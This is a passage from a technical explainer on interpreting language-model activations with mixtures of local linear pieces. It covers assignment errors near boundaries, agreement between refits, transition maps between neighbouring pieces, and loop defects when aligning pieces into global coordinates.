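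For language models, the main evidence is Shafran and colleagues' comparison of starting centroids. Besides the mean distances given earlier, it covers the number of training steps and how much the distances vary:

| Starting centroids | Training steps | Mean distance between centroids | Standard deviation of distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 28,008 | 108 | 65 |
| Randomly chosen activations | 26,136 | 144 | 106 |
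| Random positions | 38,880 | 72 | 10 |

Random positions in a high-dimensional space are all about equally far apart, so the standard deviation of 10 may mean that many centroids stayed close to where they started.

The comparison doesn't measure how many activations change pieces. Two fits could have the same mean distance between centroids and still divide the activations differently.

### Error rates near intersecting subspaces

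Subspace clustering datasets come with true labels, so researchers can measure actual error rates. They usually find that errors concentrate where surfaces meet. *Spectral Clustering Based on Local PCA* (2013) proves that, for two intersecting surfaces, its method separates the points correctly except within a certain distance of the intersection. That distance depends on the surfaces' curvature, their separation, and the angle at which they cross. For a more complex version of the method, the paper does not rule out that points near the intersection form their own cluster, which an analyst could mistake for an extra concept.

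*Large sample spectral analysis of graph-based multi-manifold clustering* (2021) measures the errors on simulated surfaces. Its own method links points through paths that don't turn sharply, and the paper compares it with clustering based on local PCA:

| Surfaces | Error, path method | Error, local PCA |
|---|---|---|
| Two spheres | 0.49% | 3.1% |
| Sphere and plane | 0.78% | 1.19% |
| Sphere and line | 0.22% | 16.43% |
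| Two planes and a line | 0.38% | 32.17% |
| Three planes through one line | 14.72% | 43.66% |

For the two spheres and the sphere and plane, most of the points that local PCA misassigned lay near the intersection. Its errors were much larger when a line met a sphere or plane. Local PCA requires the user to choose one dimension for all surfaces, so the cases with a line resemble a mixture with one fixed rank, although the shapes also differ in other ways.

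Two subspaces of a high-dimensional space can share many dimensions and still be easy to separate. A standard test draws 200 points from each of two ten-dimensional subspaces in a 200-dimensional space and varies how many dimensions they share. *A geometric analysis of subspace clustering with outliers* (2011) reports almost no clustering error even with six shared dimensions. *Robust Subspace Clustering via Thresholding* (2013) also finds an error close to zero, as long as the intersection isn't too large. With six shared dimensions, on average 40% of a random point's squared length still lies in its subspace's four unshared dimensions, so few points lie near the intersection.

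Activations are harder to assign to the right piece when a feature is curved, because a densely filled curve has many activations right next to a boundary. The low error rates for random subspaces therefore don't carry over to curved features. They are a better guide for features that form separate clusters, such as the weekdays.

### A procedure for real activations

Without true labels, an analyst can look for doubtful assignments in five steps:

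1. For each activation, compute the log-odds between the best and the second-best piece. This is the margin.
2. Check whether the best piece fits the activation at all, and set aside those that no piece fits.
3. Flag the remaining activations with small margins as boundary points, for example those with log-odds below 2.2, the edge of the mixed zone on the circle.
4. For each flagged activation, compare the errors of the two reconstructions and the distance between them.
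5. Refit the mixture with other random seeds, and report how often the assignments agree, separately for boundary and interior points.

Printing the weight, log-determinant and distance terms of the log-odds separately also helps to identify the cause of a doubtful assignment. In the 2.7° strip on the circle, the distance term favours the neighbour, and the weight term alone reverses the result.

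Converting a margin into a distance requires knowing how quickly the log-odds can change as an activation moves. *Gaussian Core LoRA* (2026), which uses a Gaussian mixture in a method for erasing concepts from a model, shows that this rate has an upper limit if the activations stay in a bounded region and each piece's spread lies between fixed limits. An activation must move at least the margin divided by this upper limit before its assignment changes.

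Lipor and Balzano (2016), in *Leveraging Union of Subspace Structure to Improve Constrained Clustering*, define a margin from distances alone:

1 − (distance to the closest subspace) / (distance to the second closest).

Lipor and Balzano prove that, under certain conditions on the noise and the angles between two subspaces, a point near the intersection probably has a smaller margin than a typical point. On images of faces and digits, low margins strongly indicated errors. When a person answered questions about the lowest-margin images first, their algorithm needed roughly half as many answers as a competing method to reach a perfect clustering. But small margins don't account for every error. Even when they fitted each subspace to the images with the correct label, some images were closer to another subspace.

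The two margins can give very different results in a language model. Suppose an activation has 4,096 entries and, before noise with a variance of 1 is added to each entry, lies on one ten-dimensional piece and 10 units from another. The noise alone moves it about 64 units from either piece, so the distance margin is only 0.012. But if the pieces have equal weights and determinants, the log-odds are about 50, which makes the assignment practically certain under the mixture. The log-odds measure how much more probable one piece is than the other under the mixture, while the distance margin measures how much choosing that piece improves the reconstruction. Because log-odds from real mixtures can be overconfident, it is safer to flag a fixed share of activations, such as the 5% with the smallest margins, than to rely on the 2.2 threshold alone.

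### Activations that no piece fits

Responsibilities always sum to 1, so every activation is assigned to some piece, even when all the pieces describe it badly. Shafran and colleagues name this as a limitation of MFA. If an activation comes from a region that was rare or absent in the training text, the mixture may assign it to the nearest piece and reconstruct it with a large error. Adding pieces improves coverage of the training text but doesn't guarantee a good fit in regions the text didn't cover.

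The margin can't detect these activations. On the circle with noise variance 0.0025, the centre of the ring is equally far from all eight pieces, so its margin is zero, and step 3 alone would flag it as a boundary point. A point that fits badly can also have a large margin. For example, a point at radius 2, twice as far out as the circle, and 5° from the middle of an arc is closer to the extended line of a piece whose middle is 50° away than to the line of its own arc. The mixture assigns the point to that distant piece with log-odds of about 36 over the runner-up, even though the fit is terrible. The point's squared distance from the piece, in units of the piece's own spread, is 84, compared with an average of 2 for points that the piece produced.

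Step 2 therefore uses the squared distance to the best piece. If MFA modeled Llama-3.1-8B's activations exactly, this distance would average 4,096 for activations from that piece, with a standard deviation of about 91. Real activations won't follow this distribution exactly, so it is better to compare each distance with those for the same piece on held-out text similar to the training text. An activation beyond the 99th percentile of those held-out distances, for example, belongs in a separate group. A true boundary point has a small margin and fits both pieces.

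### Agreement between refits

The numbering of pieces is arbitrary, so comparing two fits first requires matching their pieces. *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable* (2026) uses Hungarian matching, a standard algorithm that finds the best one-to-one pairing. It sorted 1,625 data points from Qwen3, a family of language models, into four clusters with K-means, repeated this from 50 random starts, and assigned 251 points from another model to the clusters from each repeat. In 42 of the 50 repeats, the largest group of these points fell into the same cluster as before. This supports a claim about the group, but individual points can still change clusters without affecting that count.

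For a mixture with thousands of pieces, matching pieces one-to-one between fits works poorly whenever one fit splits a piece that another keeps whole. Counting pairs of activations, as Lipor, Hong and colleagues do, avoids the problem because two activations either share a piece or don't. But with 8,000 equally common pieces, two unrelated fits would agree on 99.97% of random pairs, since almost all pairs are in different pieces in both fits. A useful score therefore counts only pairs that share a piece in at least one fit.

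Boundary and interior points need separate scores because overall agreement doesn't show where the changes occur. On the circle, if a refit moves every boundary by 5°, 11% of activations change pieces, so overall agreement is 89%. However, half of the activations in the mixed zones around the original boundaries change, compared with only 2% of the rest.

Two refits can disagree about which piece an activation belongs to even when both are accurate. On an evenly filled circle, rotating all eight boundaries together leaves the likelihood unchanged, so the data don't determine where the boundaries go. Two fits that differ by a random rotation therefore disagree on 25% of activations on average.

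Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) show a similar pattern. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 with different random seeds. On average, a feature from one SAE had a close match in another about 75% of the time. Most features recurred in nearly every SAE, while a smaller group recurred in almost none. But together the unstable features covered a subspace that did recur. Similarly, a group of neighbouring pieces in a mixture may cover the same region in every fit even though the boundaries inside it move.

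Agreement between runs doesn't guarantee correctness either. Lipor, Hong and colleagues combined 1,000 runs on USPS, a dataset of handwritten digits, and got an error of 15.8%, but a single fit reached 7.7%. Only 17 of the 1,000 runs were better than the combined result, so most runs shared errors that a few avoided.

### Whether a wrong piece changes the interpretation

One could test directly whether an assignment conflicts with the network by replacing the activation with each of the two reconstructions in turn and comparing the model's next-token predictions with the original ones. If the second-best piece preserved the predictions clearly better, the assignment would conflict with the network. There seems to be no published test of this kind for a mixture. Gerasimov and colleagues ran a comparable test on SAEs, removing features from the reconstruction before putting it back into GPT-2.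 Removing unstable features increased the prediction error much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. An unstable part of a description may therefore have little effect on the output, but it is not known whether this holds for unstable assignments.

The choice of piece also matters more for some variables than for others. As a control for their localization tests, Shafran and colleagues fitted a single factor analyzer, which has no boundaries. It matched the mixture on continent, language and country. On the multiple-choice task, it reached 35.0% in Gemma-2-2B, compared with 80.2% for the mixture, and 34.8% in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 70.5%. The multiple-choice task is therefore the better place to look for causal effects of misassignment.

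The themes of neighbouring pieces roughly indicate how often assigning an activation to the wrong piece would change its interpretation. In Shafran and colleagues' study of 670 pieces, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, 36% with at least two, and 20% with all three. Adding these shares gives an average of 1.17 matching neighbours out of three, or 39%. If misassigned activations went to one of the three neighbours at random, the theme would change in about 61% of cases.

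That figure probably overstates real errors, since an activation near a boundary is likely to resemble those on both sides. The study can't confirm this because it compared typical contexts for each piece, not contexts near a boundary. Also, the piece with the nearest centroid isn't always the one that competes for an activation.

A smaller experiment suggests that assignments to a completely unrelated piece are uncommon. For 50 activations from ordinary text, Shafran and colleagues checked whether the description of the centroid and the position within the piece made sense in context. Weighted by size, 96% of the MFA contributions made sense. This check could easily miss a mistake between neighbouring pieces with the same theme, such as two pieces about similar emotions.

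## Matching the coordinates of two neighbouring pieces

Two neighbouring pieces can reconstruct an activation at nearly the same point and still give it very different local coordinates. When an activation on the circle crosses a boundary, its reconstruction moves by 0.039, but its local coordinate drops from +0.383 to −0.383, a change about twenty times as large. A plot of the coordinate against the angle is a sawtooth with eight of these drops. Someone who used the coordinate to track a variable in a language model could report a sudden reversal where the activation had barely changed.

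Two neighbouring pieces can reconstruct their shared points identically and still use unrelated coordinates. Paik, Park and Park (2022) found in *Atlas Flow* that curved pieces fitted to separate parts of a torus joined badly at the edges. They let the parts overlap and added a penalty that pulls each piece's reconstruction of a shared point towards the average of the reconstructions. The penalty depends only on the reconstructed points in the data space, so it would stay the same if someone reversed the sign of one piece's coordinates and adjusted its decoder to match. Converting one piece's coordinates into the other's takes a separate rule, the transition map.

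### Why the coordinates differ

Each piece measures from its own centroid, and on the circle this difference in origin explains almost the whole jump. Let a be the coordinate in one piece, b the coordinate in the next, and φ the activation's angle past the boundary. Then

b = a − 2 sin(22.5°) cos φ ≈ a − 0.765 cos φ.

Near the boundary, cos φ is almost 1, so subtracting 0.765 from a gives approximately b. This rule is accurate to 0.002 within 4.25° of the boundary, which is the mixed zone for a noise variance of 0.0025. In the middle of the first arc, the error is 0.058, so a transition map, like the pieces it connects, is only accurate locally.

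The axes differ as well, since their rotation and signs are arbitrary within each piece. The units also differ, because an MFA scales each local coordinate relative to the piece's own spread. If one piece has twice its neighbour's spread along a shared direction, the same step in activation space changes its coordinate half as much as the neighbour's.

An affine map, which multiplies the coordinates by a matrix and adds a shift, can correct all of these differences exactly. It can't always correct for tilt, which occurs when the two subspaces point in different directions. Principal angles measure tilt. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The next is the smallest angle among the directions perpendicular to that first pair, and repeating this gives ten angles for two ten-dimensional pieces. At 0° the pieces share a direction.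 At 60° a step along the principal direction in one piece has half its length when projected onto the other, and at 90° its projection has zero length.

### Fitting a map to the overlap

The usual repair compares the two sets of coordinates for activations that both pieces describe:

1. Collect activations from both sides of the boundary that both pieces reconstruct acceptably, and set some of them aside for testing.
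2. Give each piece a basis of perpendicular unit vectors, the columns of a matrix U, that spans the same subspace as its loadings. Compute y_A = U_Aᵀ(x − μ_A) and y_B = U_Bᵀ(x − μ_B) for every activation. Both are now distances in activation space, which removes the difference in units.
3. Subtract the average of each set, ȳ_A and ȳ_B, to get centred coordinates ỹ_A and ỹ_B.
4. Compute the matrix M = Σ ỹ_B ỹ_Aᵀ, summed over the activations, and its singular value decomposition M = P S Qᵀ. Here P and Q are orthogonal matrices (rotations or reflections), and S is diagonal with no negative entries.
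5. Convert coordinates with y_B ≈ ȳ_B + O(y_A − ȳ_A), where O = P Qᵀ.
6. Apply the map to the activations set aside, and report the typical error together with the principal angles. The cosines of these angles are the singular values of U_BᵀU_A.

Finding the best orthogonal matrix O is known as the Procrustes problem. The solution in step 5 follows from expanding the squared error, Σ |ỹ_B − Oỹ_A|². The only term that depends on O is −2 tr(OᵀM), where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Substituting the decomposition turns tr(OᵀM) into tr(S QᵀOᵀP). The matrix QᵀOᵀP is orthogonal, so none of its diagonal entries can exceed 1, and this trace is largest when the matrix is the identity, which gives O = P Qᵀ. Reflections have to be allowed here because the signs of the axes are arbitrary, although methods for aligning physical shapes often forbid them.

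An affine fit replaces O with an unrestricted matrix, M(Σ ỹ_A ỹ_Aᵀ)⁻¹. It can stretch and shear, but for two ten-dimensional pieces it has 110 free parameters, compared with 55 for the orthogonal map and its shift. As a compromise, *Semantic Sections* (2026), a proposal for following features across local charts of a model's activations, allows learning an unrestricted map and then keeping only its polar factor, the orthogonal matrix closest to it. The polar factor matches the Procrustes solution when the first piece's coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal spread in every direction, but can differ from it otherwise.

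*A Gauge Theory of Superposition* describes a procedure for language models that begins the same way. It links clusters with nearby centroids, builds an overlap set for each linked pair, and computes the coordinates of each activation in that set in both clusters' PCA bases. It then uses these coordinates to derive a measure of shearing for the pair.

The principal angles help to interpret the error. A large error with small angles suggests a poor fit, noise or too few activations. A large error with large angles suggests that the pieces describe different kinds of variation, in which case no map can help. A bending curve produces a small error with large angles. For example, the lines on the circle are 45° apart, but a shift alone converts their coordinates almost perfectly because the curve turns from one line to the other. As a baseline, all ten angles between two random ten-dimensional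 subspaces of Llama-3.1-8B's 4,096-dimensional space would be above roughly 84°. Nobody seems to have published principal angles for neighbouring pieces of a mixture fitted to a language model, but the mixtures that Shafran and colleagues released contain everything needed to compute them.

### When the overlap is too narrow

Defining the overlap as the activations whose two best pieces nearly tie can reverse the sign of the map on the circle. Movement along the circle raises both coordinates, a and b. Noise that pushes an activation outwards raises a and lowers b, because the boundary lies on the positive side of one piece and the negative side of the other. When the strip of near-ties is very narrow, it contains little movement along the circle, so the noise dominates.

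With a noise standard deviation of 0.05, the sign comes out wrong when the strip is less than about 4° wide. Held-out activations from the same strip wouldn't reveal the mistake, because they cover the same narrow range. The test should therefore include activations from just outside the strip on both sides.

Noise distorts the affine fit even where the sign is right. In a strip 8.5° wide, unrestricted least squares gives a slope of about 0.62 instead of the correct 1. Widening the strip to 20° raises the slope to 0.92. The Procrustes fit can only choose between +1 and −1, so it gets the slope right in both cases. Even with the correct shift, its typical error is about 0.038, because the noise changes a and b by different amounts. An error of that size would not be evidence against the map.

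### When the overlap holds too few activations

Fitting an affine map between ten-dimensional pieces requires at least 11 activations, and with exactly 11 the map fits them perfectly whether or not the pieces are related. The following figures give the fitted map's average squared error as a multiple of the correct map's. They assume that the true relationship is affine, the coordinates are normally distributed and the errors are independent.

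| Activations used in the fit | Error on the same activations | Error on new activations |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.27 | 4.6 |
| 20 | 0.45 | 2.4 |
| 50 | 0.78 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 1.1 |

With 20 activations, the error on the activations used for fitting is less than a fifth of the error on new ones. About 50 activations is a reasonable minimum for an affine map of this size, if they vary in all ten directions. If they don't, some entries of S are close to zero, and the data don't determine how the corresponding directions match.

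Whether the overlap between two pieces in a language model contains this many activations depends strongly on how far apart their centroids are. An average piece in an 8K mixture accounts for about 12,500 of the 100 million training activations. Under the earlier simple model of two equally common pieces, two such pieces with centroids 5 standard deviations apart would share about 450 activations, counting those for which both responsibilities are between 10% and 90%. They would share about 16 at 7 standard deviations and 2 at 8.

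Running more text through the model adds activations to a thin overlap. It doesn't help if the pieces are separate clusters, as the weekdays seem to be, because the gap between them stays empty. No transition map exists in that case, and the analyst should report the pieces as unconnected. For thin overlaps, an orthogonal map needs less data than an affine one. The analyst can also compute a map from the pieces alone.

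### Decoding with one piece and encoding with the other

Two pieces already imply a transition map that requires no overlap activations. Take local coordinates in the first piece, decode them into a point in activation space, and encode that point with the second piece. For flat pieces and plain projection, this gives

y_B = U_Bᵀ(μ_A + U_A y_A − μ_B).

On the circle, the formula becomes b = 0.707a − 0.689. For an activation at the boundary, it gives −0.418 instead of −0.383, an error of 0.036. The fitted shift is far more accurate near the boundary because it is based on the coordinates of actual points on the circle, whereas the formula uses the decoded point, which lies on the first piece's line and is off the circle there.

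Coomans and colleagues use this construction in their Variational Atlas Autoencoders, whose curved pieces can stay closer to the data than flat ones. They first have to create overlaps between the pieces, because their assignment rule puts each data point in only one piece and so doesn't determine where one piece's coordinates should become another's.

After training, they freeze the encoders and decoders and fit a region, which they call a portal, for each ordered pair of pieces. A portal is a normal distribution over the first piece's local coordinates. To fit it, they draw coordinates z from the portal, decode each into a point x, and minimize

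−E[½ log q_A(x) + ½ log q_B(x)] + λ × (change in the portal after a round trip).

Here q_A(x) and q_B(x) are the probabilities of assigning x to the two pieces, E is the average over the draws, and λ sets the weight of the second term. Because the probabilities can't sum to more than 1, the first term is smallest when both are one half, so minimising it moves the portal to where the pieces tie. Each fit starts at the data point closest to a tie. The second term favours the part of the tie region where converting the coordinates to the other piece and back leaves the portal's distribution unchanged.

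To move between two images, the method follows a straight line in one piece's coordinates to a portal, converts the coordinates and continues in the next piece. It can cross anywhere within the portal's region, whereas an earlier method by Stolberg-Larsen and Sommer could cross only at individual data points that belonged to both pieces.

### What a round trip can and can't detect

If a transition map is correct, converting coordinates from A to B and back to A should return the original coordinates. The distance between the original and final coordinates is the round-trip error. *Learning Tangent Bundles and Characteristic Classes with Autoencoder Atlases* (2026) proves that decode-and-encode maps have no round-trip error when each piece reconstructs the points in the overlap exactly.

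When flat pieces approximate a curve, converting a coordinate to the neighbouring piece and back generally changes it. On the circle, a round trip turns a into 0.5a + 0.202, which halves the distance to a = 0.404, where the two lines cross. In general, projecting onto the neighbouring piece multiplies the length of a step along a principal direction by the cosine of the corresponding principal angle, so a round trip multiplies it by the cosine squared. Every coordinate would return unchanged only if the pieces were parallel, and parallel pieces can't follow a curve.

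The round-trip test can also pass when the map is wrong. At a = 0.404, the round-trip error on the circle is exactly zero, but the one-way conversion gives b = −0.404. An activation on the circle with that value of a has b = −0.362. An orthogonal map with the wrong sign passes the test at every point, because its inverse undoes the mistake. The converted coordinates therefore also have to be compared with those of real activations.

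Preserving the portal's distribution is an even weaker requirement. Suppose the distribution is symmetric about zero and a round trip turns every coordinate z into −z. The distribution doesn't change, but every point except zero moves. Even a map that merges points can preserve a distribution. For example, a map could fold a normal distribution centred on zero in half, sending z and −z to the same point, and then stretch the result back into the original bell shape. This map has no inverse, because the result doesn't determine which of the two points it came from. The term used for fitting portals is looser still, because it compares the portal with a normal distribution that has the same mean and covariance as the points after the round trip. Any change that preserves the mean and covariance goes undetected.

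Coomans and colleagues acknowledge that their second term doesn't make the transition invertible at each point, and they offer an optional correction. It trains the encoders and decoders further to reduce the average squared round-trip error in both directions, while keeping the original training loss to preserve the quality of the pieces. They scale distances so that an error of 1 is as large as a typical coordinate vector, which makes the errors comparable between pieces.

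The paper tests the method on a double torus, covered by four two-dimensional pieces, and on images with 16 or 128 coordinates per piece. It is unclear how much the correction helps, because the paper's tables cover image quality and training settings but not round-trip errors before or after the correction. The evidence for the transitions is visual. Paths across the double torus stay near the surface, and images remain realistic as they pass through a portal. A path can look smooth even if the coordinates are not invertible, so anyone applying the method to activations should measure the round-trip error first.

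### Defining transition maps separately from the pieces

Decode-and-encode maps depend on the shapes of the pieces. Robinett, Madejski and colleagues (2025) point out in *Atlas-based Manifold Representations for Interpretable Riemannian Machine Learning* that the surfaces of two neighbouring pieces may not touch, because each piece comes from its own regression. Strictly defined, a transition map exists only where the surfaces coincide. Robinett and colleagues drop this requirement and store the transition maps as separate objects. The pieces then only convert coordinates into points in data space, while the transition maps determine how the whole surface fits together.

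The fitting procedure Atlas-Learn divides the data into clusters and runs PCA in each to find a flat piece. It then fits a quadratic function to how far the data bend away from that piece, and finds the smallest ellipsoid containing each cluster. To move from one piece to another, it computes the point on the first piece's curved surface, subtracts the second piece's origin and projects the result onto the second piece's plane. This is decode-and-encode with a curved decoder, although the definition would allow any smooth one-to-one map.

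The transition formula in the paper's main text omits the quadratic term, and an erratum in the supplement adds it. On the circle, including a fitted quadratic term would reduce the transition error at the boundary from 0.036 to about 0.0005. In a 30-piece application to blood cells, however, some pieces had too few cells to determine the term, so Atlas-Learn set it to zero, which restores the flat formula.

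Robinett and colleagues also give a condition that prevents two different points from receiving the same coordinates in the next piece. If the planes are at an angle θ, the slope of the first surface relative to its own plane must stay below tan(90° − θ). For planes 45° apart, the limit is 1. The arcs on the circle have a slope of 0.41 at their ends, where they are steepest, so they satisfy the condition.

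The transition maps are separate from the pieces, so they can be inconsistent with them. To measure this, Robinett and colleagues decode a point with the first piece, convert its coordinates, decode again with the second piece and take the distance between the two results. They call the largest such distance the discrepancy. It is measured in data space, so unlike the residual of a fitted map, it doesn't depend on how either piece's axes are rotated or scaled. For flat pieces on the circle, the distance is about 0.015 for an activation at the boundary. Robinett and colleagues also sketch a proof that the discrepancy of Atlas-Learn goes to zero as the amount of data and the number of pieces grow.

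Robinett and colleagues tested the complete method but didn't test its transitions separately. With 64 pieces fitted to 10,000 points on a surface of small image patches, the method preserved distances along the surface better than common dimensionality-reduction methods. On the blood cells, simulated paths stayed closer to the data than paths computed without the pieces. Both results suggest that the transition errors were tolerable for these tasks. The researchers say that these errors still need rigorous evaluation and can build up when a path crosses several boundaries.

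## Checking that coordinates agree across many pieces

Transition maps can be accurate at every boundary and still be inconsistent over a longer route. On the circle, each map subtracts about 0.765 from the local coordinate when an activation moves anticlockwise into the next piece. An analyst could try to put all eight pieces on one scale by giving each piece an offset 0.765 larger than the piece before it. The coordinates then agree at seven boundaries, but at the eighth, the first piece would need an offset 8 × 0.765 ≈ 6.12 larger than the one it already has. This is the perimeter of the octagon through the eight boundary points, which is slightly less than the full turn of 6.28 because the coordinates run along straight lines.

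Other offsets only move the mismatch of 6.12 to other boundaries or divide it among them. No continuous rule can give every point on a circle its own number. For any continuous rule that assigns a number to each point, the difference between a point's number and the opposite point's number reverses sign after half a turn. The difference must therefore be zero somewhere along the way, where two opposite points have the same number. Two numbers, such as the horizontal and vertical positions, can label every point continuously and uniquely.

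### A sign flip that no convention removes

A loop can also reverse a coordinate. We can describe a straight line on a page by its orientation and its distance from the centre of the page, positive on one side and negative on the other. After the orientation turns by 180°, it is the same as at the start, but the positive and negative sides have swapped. The set of all such lines is a Möbius band, a strip whose ends join with a half twist.

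Suppose several pieces cover the band, and each has one coordinate for orientation and one for distance. Each transition map either keeps the sign of the distance or reverses it. Reversing the distance axis in one piece changes the signs of the maps into and out of that piece, so the product of all signs around the loop stays the same. On a Möbius band the product is −1, so at least one boundary reverses the distance, whichever direction each piece's axis points. On the circle, the product for the local coordinates is always +1, even if the fitting procedure set each piece's direction at random.

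### Triple overlaps and the loop defect

Where three pieces A, B and C all describe an activation, converting its coordinates from A to B and then to C should give the same result as converting directly from A to C. If each map has the form y_B = O_BA y_A + t_BA, with a matrix O and a shift t, this requires

O_CA = O_CB O_BA and t_CA = O_CB t_BA + t_CB.

The condition on triple overlaps makes the maps consistent wherever three pieces meet, but it doesn't guarantee one coordinate system for the whole surface. On the circle, no three pieces meet, so the condition holds trivially, but the mismatch of 6.12 still exists.

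A loop defect detects disagreements that the triple condition misses. Composing the maps around a closed chain of pieces gives a map from the starting piece to itself, y → Hy + h. If the maps agree, H is the identity and h is zero. On the circle, H = 1 but h = −6.12. Around the Möbius band, H reverses one axis. Rotating the axes of any other piece in the chain leaves H unchanged, because the rotation enters one map and cancels in the next. Rotating the axes of the starting piece changes the entries of H but not its distance from the identity.

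A connected graph with N pieces and E links has E − N + 1 independent loops. One can always choose coordinates that agree along a spanning tree, a set of N − 1 links that connects every piece without forming a loop. Any disagreement then appears on the remaining links.

### Defects from holes, curvature and estimation error

The circle's defect exists because the loop goes around a hole, but curvature can cause a defect without one. A football has 32 flat panels, and at each of its 60 corners a pentagon meets two hexagons. Their angles add up to 108° + 120° + 120° = 348°, which is 12° short of a full turn. If someone carries an arrow around a corner, unfolding each panel flat against the next, the arrow comes back turned by 12°. Orthogonal maps between flat pieces on a sphere produce the same kind of rotation even with perfect data. A rotation around a small loop therefore doesn't prove that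 the pieces lack shared coordinates. The three panels at a corner can share one pair of coordinates if the maps may also stretch.

Estimation error produces defects of a third kind, and the three behave differently:

- A hole or a twist gives the same defect however finely the pieces divide the surface, and more data doesn't shrink it.
- A rotation from curvature shrinks with the area that the loop encloses.
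- Sampling error shrinks with the number of activations per overlap and grows with the number of maps in the loop.

On the circle, noise is far too small to explain the total shift of 6.12. With a noise standard deviation of 0.05 and 50 activations in each overlap, each shift has a standard error of about 0.005, and the sum of the eight shifts has a standard error of about 0.015.

### Aligning all pieces at once

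Three methods from 2001 and 2002 look for one global coordinate system instead of testing loops. Roweis, Saul and Hinton (2001), in *Global Coordination of Local Linear Models*, train the mixture and its alignment together. Each piece converts its local coordinates into global coordinates g with a linear map and a shift, and training maximises

Σ_n log p(x_n) − λ Σ_n KL( q(g, k | x_n) ‖ p(g, k | x_n) ).

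The first term is the usual likelihood of an MFA. In the second, p is the mixture's own distribution over global coordinates and pieces for data point x_n, and q is an approximation that allows only a single peak in g. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from p. If two pieces both assign high probability to a point but place it at different global coordinates, p has two peaks and the penalty rises. Training holds nothing fixed, so the pieces themselves can turn to fit their neighbours. Roweis and colleagues set the weight λ to 1 in their experiments and call this value arbitrary.

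Training can get stuck in poor solutions, so Roweis and colleagues started it from the output of locally linear embedding (LLE), which places points so that the weights relating each point to its neighbours stay the same. With 64 pieces and two global coordinates, their method arranged 2,000 video frames of a face roughly by pose and expression.

Teh and Roweis (2002), in *Automatic Alignment of Local Representations*, keep the trained mixture fixed and fit only the alignment. The global coordinates of a data point are

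y = Σ_k R_k(x) (L_k ẑ_k + l_k),

where the matrices L_k and shifts l_k are the unknowns. Averaging makes sense here because each piece has already converted its coordinates to a common scale. The method minimises Σ_n |y_n − Σ_m w_nm y_m|², where the weights w_nm are those that best rebuild x_n from its nearest neighbours in the original space. The global coordinates must also have mean zero, unit variance and no correlation, which rules out placing every point at zero. An eigenvector computation finds the best solution directly, so there are no poor local solutions. Its matrix has one row for each piece and one for each local coordinate. For 8,000 pieces of rank 10 that is 88,000 rows, or about 62 gigabytes if stored in full at double precision.

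Fixing the pieces before aligning them makes some errors permanent. Roweis and colleagues show a case where noise has turned one piece at right angles to the curve. No later alignment can repair it, because the piece doesn't contain the direction along the curve.

Brand (2002), in *Charting a Manifold*, also finds the patches first, then merges them by minimising a convex function with a closed-form solution. According to Teh and Roweis, this function is quadratic and similar to the one used in joint training, but the method centres a local model on every data point, so the problem grows with the dataset. They expect that the method could work with fewer local models.

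All three methods look for a global coordinate system, and Roweis and colleagues explicitly assume that the surface can be flattened without stretching. If no such system exists, the methods can return a misleading answer instead of an error. For example, suppose the target coordinate on a circle is a single number. Assigning the values 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2, 1 to the eight boundary points and interpolating inside each piece makes all neighbouring pieces agree exactly where they meet, but points on opposite halves of the circle share a value. None of the objectives penalises this directly, because each compares only the pieces that describe one data point, or a data point with its neighbours. Joint training could also shrink the overlap at one boundary until hardly any data points belong to both pieces, which lowers the penalty without resolving the conflict.

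Adding a dimension can separate distant activations that share a label. Teh and Roweis fitted 30 one-dimensional pieces to 6,000 noisy points on a trefoil, a knotted closed curve, and aligned them in two dimensions, where the pieces formed a ring. An analyst who doesn't know the shape can repeat the alignment with one more global coordinate and check whether activations that shared a label move apart.

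### Loop measurements in three language models

Hossein Javidnia's *A Gauge Theory of Superposition* applies these ideas to language models. Javidnia collected about 200,000 token activations from layer 16 of Llama 3.2 3B Instruct as it processed encyclopedia articles, web pages and code. K-means divided them into 128 clusters, and PCA gave each cluster a basis B of 32 directions. Each cluster formed candidate pairs with the six clusters whose centroids were closest to its own. The overlap of two clusters was the set of activations whose two nearest centroids were theirs, and it had to contain at least 256 activations. Of the 580 candidate pairs, 192 yielded a map.

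For each pair of clusters u and v, Javidnia computed two orthogonal matrices, Q and P. Q was found by regressing one set of overlap coordinates on the other. P was found using only the two bases, as the orthogonal matrix closest to B_vᵀB_u. The shearing score is the normalised distance between Q and P, which is 0 if they agree and about 0.71 if they are unrelated rotations. Javidnia also multiplied the matrices PᵀQ around a loop. The loop score is the distance between this product and the identity, which is about 1 for an unrelated rotation.

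| Model and layer | Median shearing | Mean loop score | Independent loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 4 | 0.262 | 0.668 | 24 |
| Llama, layer 8 | 0.214 | 0.578 | 76 |
| Llama, layer 12 | 0.162 | 0.430 | 101 |
| Llama, layer 16 | 0.206 | 0.554 | 84 |
| Llama, layer 20 | 0.208 | 0.607 | 85 |
| Llama, layer 24 | 0.225 | 0.588 | 80 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct, layer 16 | 0.239 | 0.690 | 61 |
| Gemma 2 2B IT, layer 16 | 0.173 | 0.546 | 80 |
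| Llama, layer 16, random bases | 0.644 | 1.002 | 84 |

Rotating every direction by about 46° would give a loop score of 0.554. The result is stable. Mean loop scores ranged from 0.545 to 0.558 across five random seeds, although all five runs used the same activations and clusters. The mean stayed between 0.537 and 0.576 when the number of clusters varied from 64 to 256 and the number of directions from 16 to 32.

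### Whether these scores exceed estimation error

The last row of the table uses random directions instead of the PCA bases. The PCA bases fit together much better than the random ones, but we can't tell from this comparison whether their scores are larger than noise alone would produce, because the random bases mark the top of the scale. The missing control is a simulation in which the pieces have consistent coordinates by construction and the overlaps have the same sizes and noise as the real ones.

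The resampling experiments partly fill this gap. On one well-conditioned link, the shearing score fell from 0.074 with 256 activations to 0.040 with 2,736. The squared score closely fits a constant plus a term proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of activations. Under this fit, sampling error accounts for nearly four fifths of the squared score at 256 activations, the smallest overlap allowed. But the same amount of error would explain only about a tenth of the square of the mean score, 0.20. The scores for two loops fell from 0.486 to 0.445 and from 0.568 to 0.530 as the samples grew, and changed little after the first 512 to 1,024 activations, so small samples are not the main cause of these two scores.

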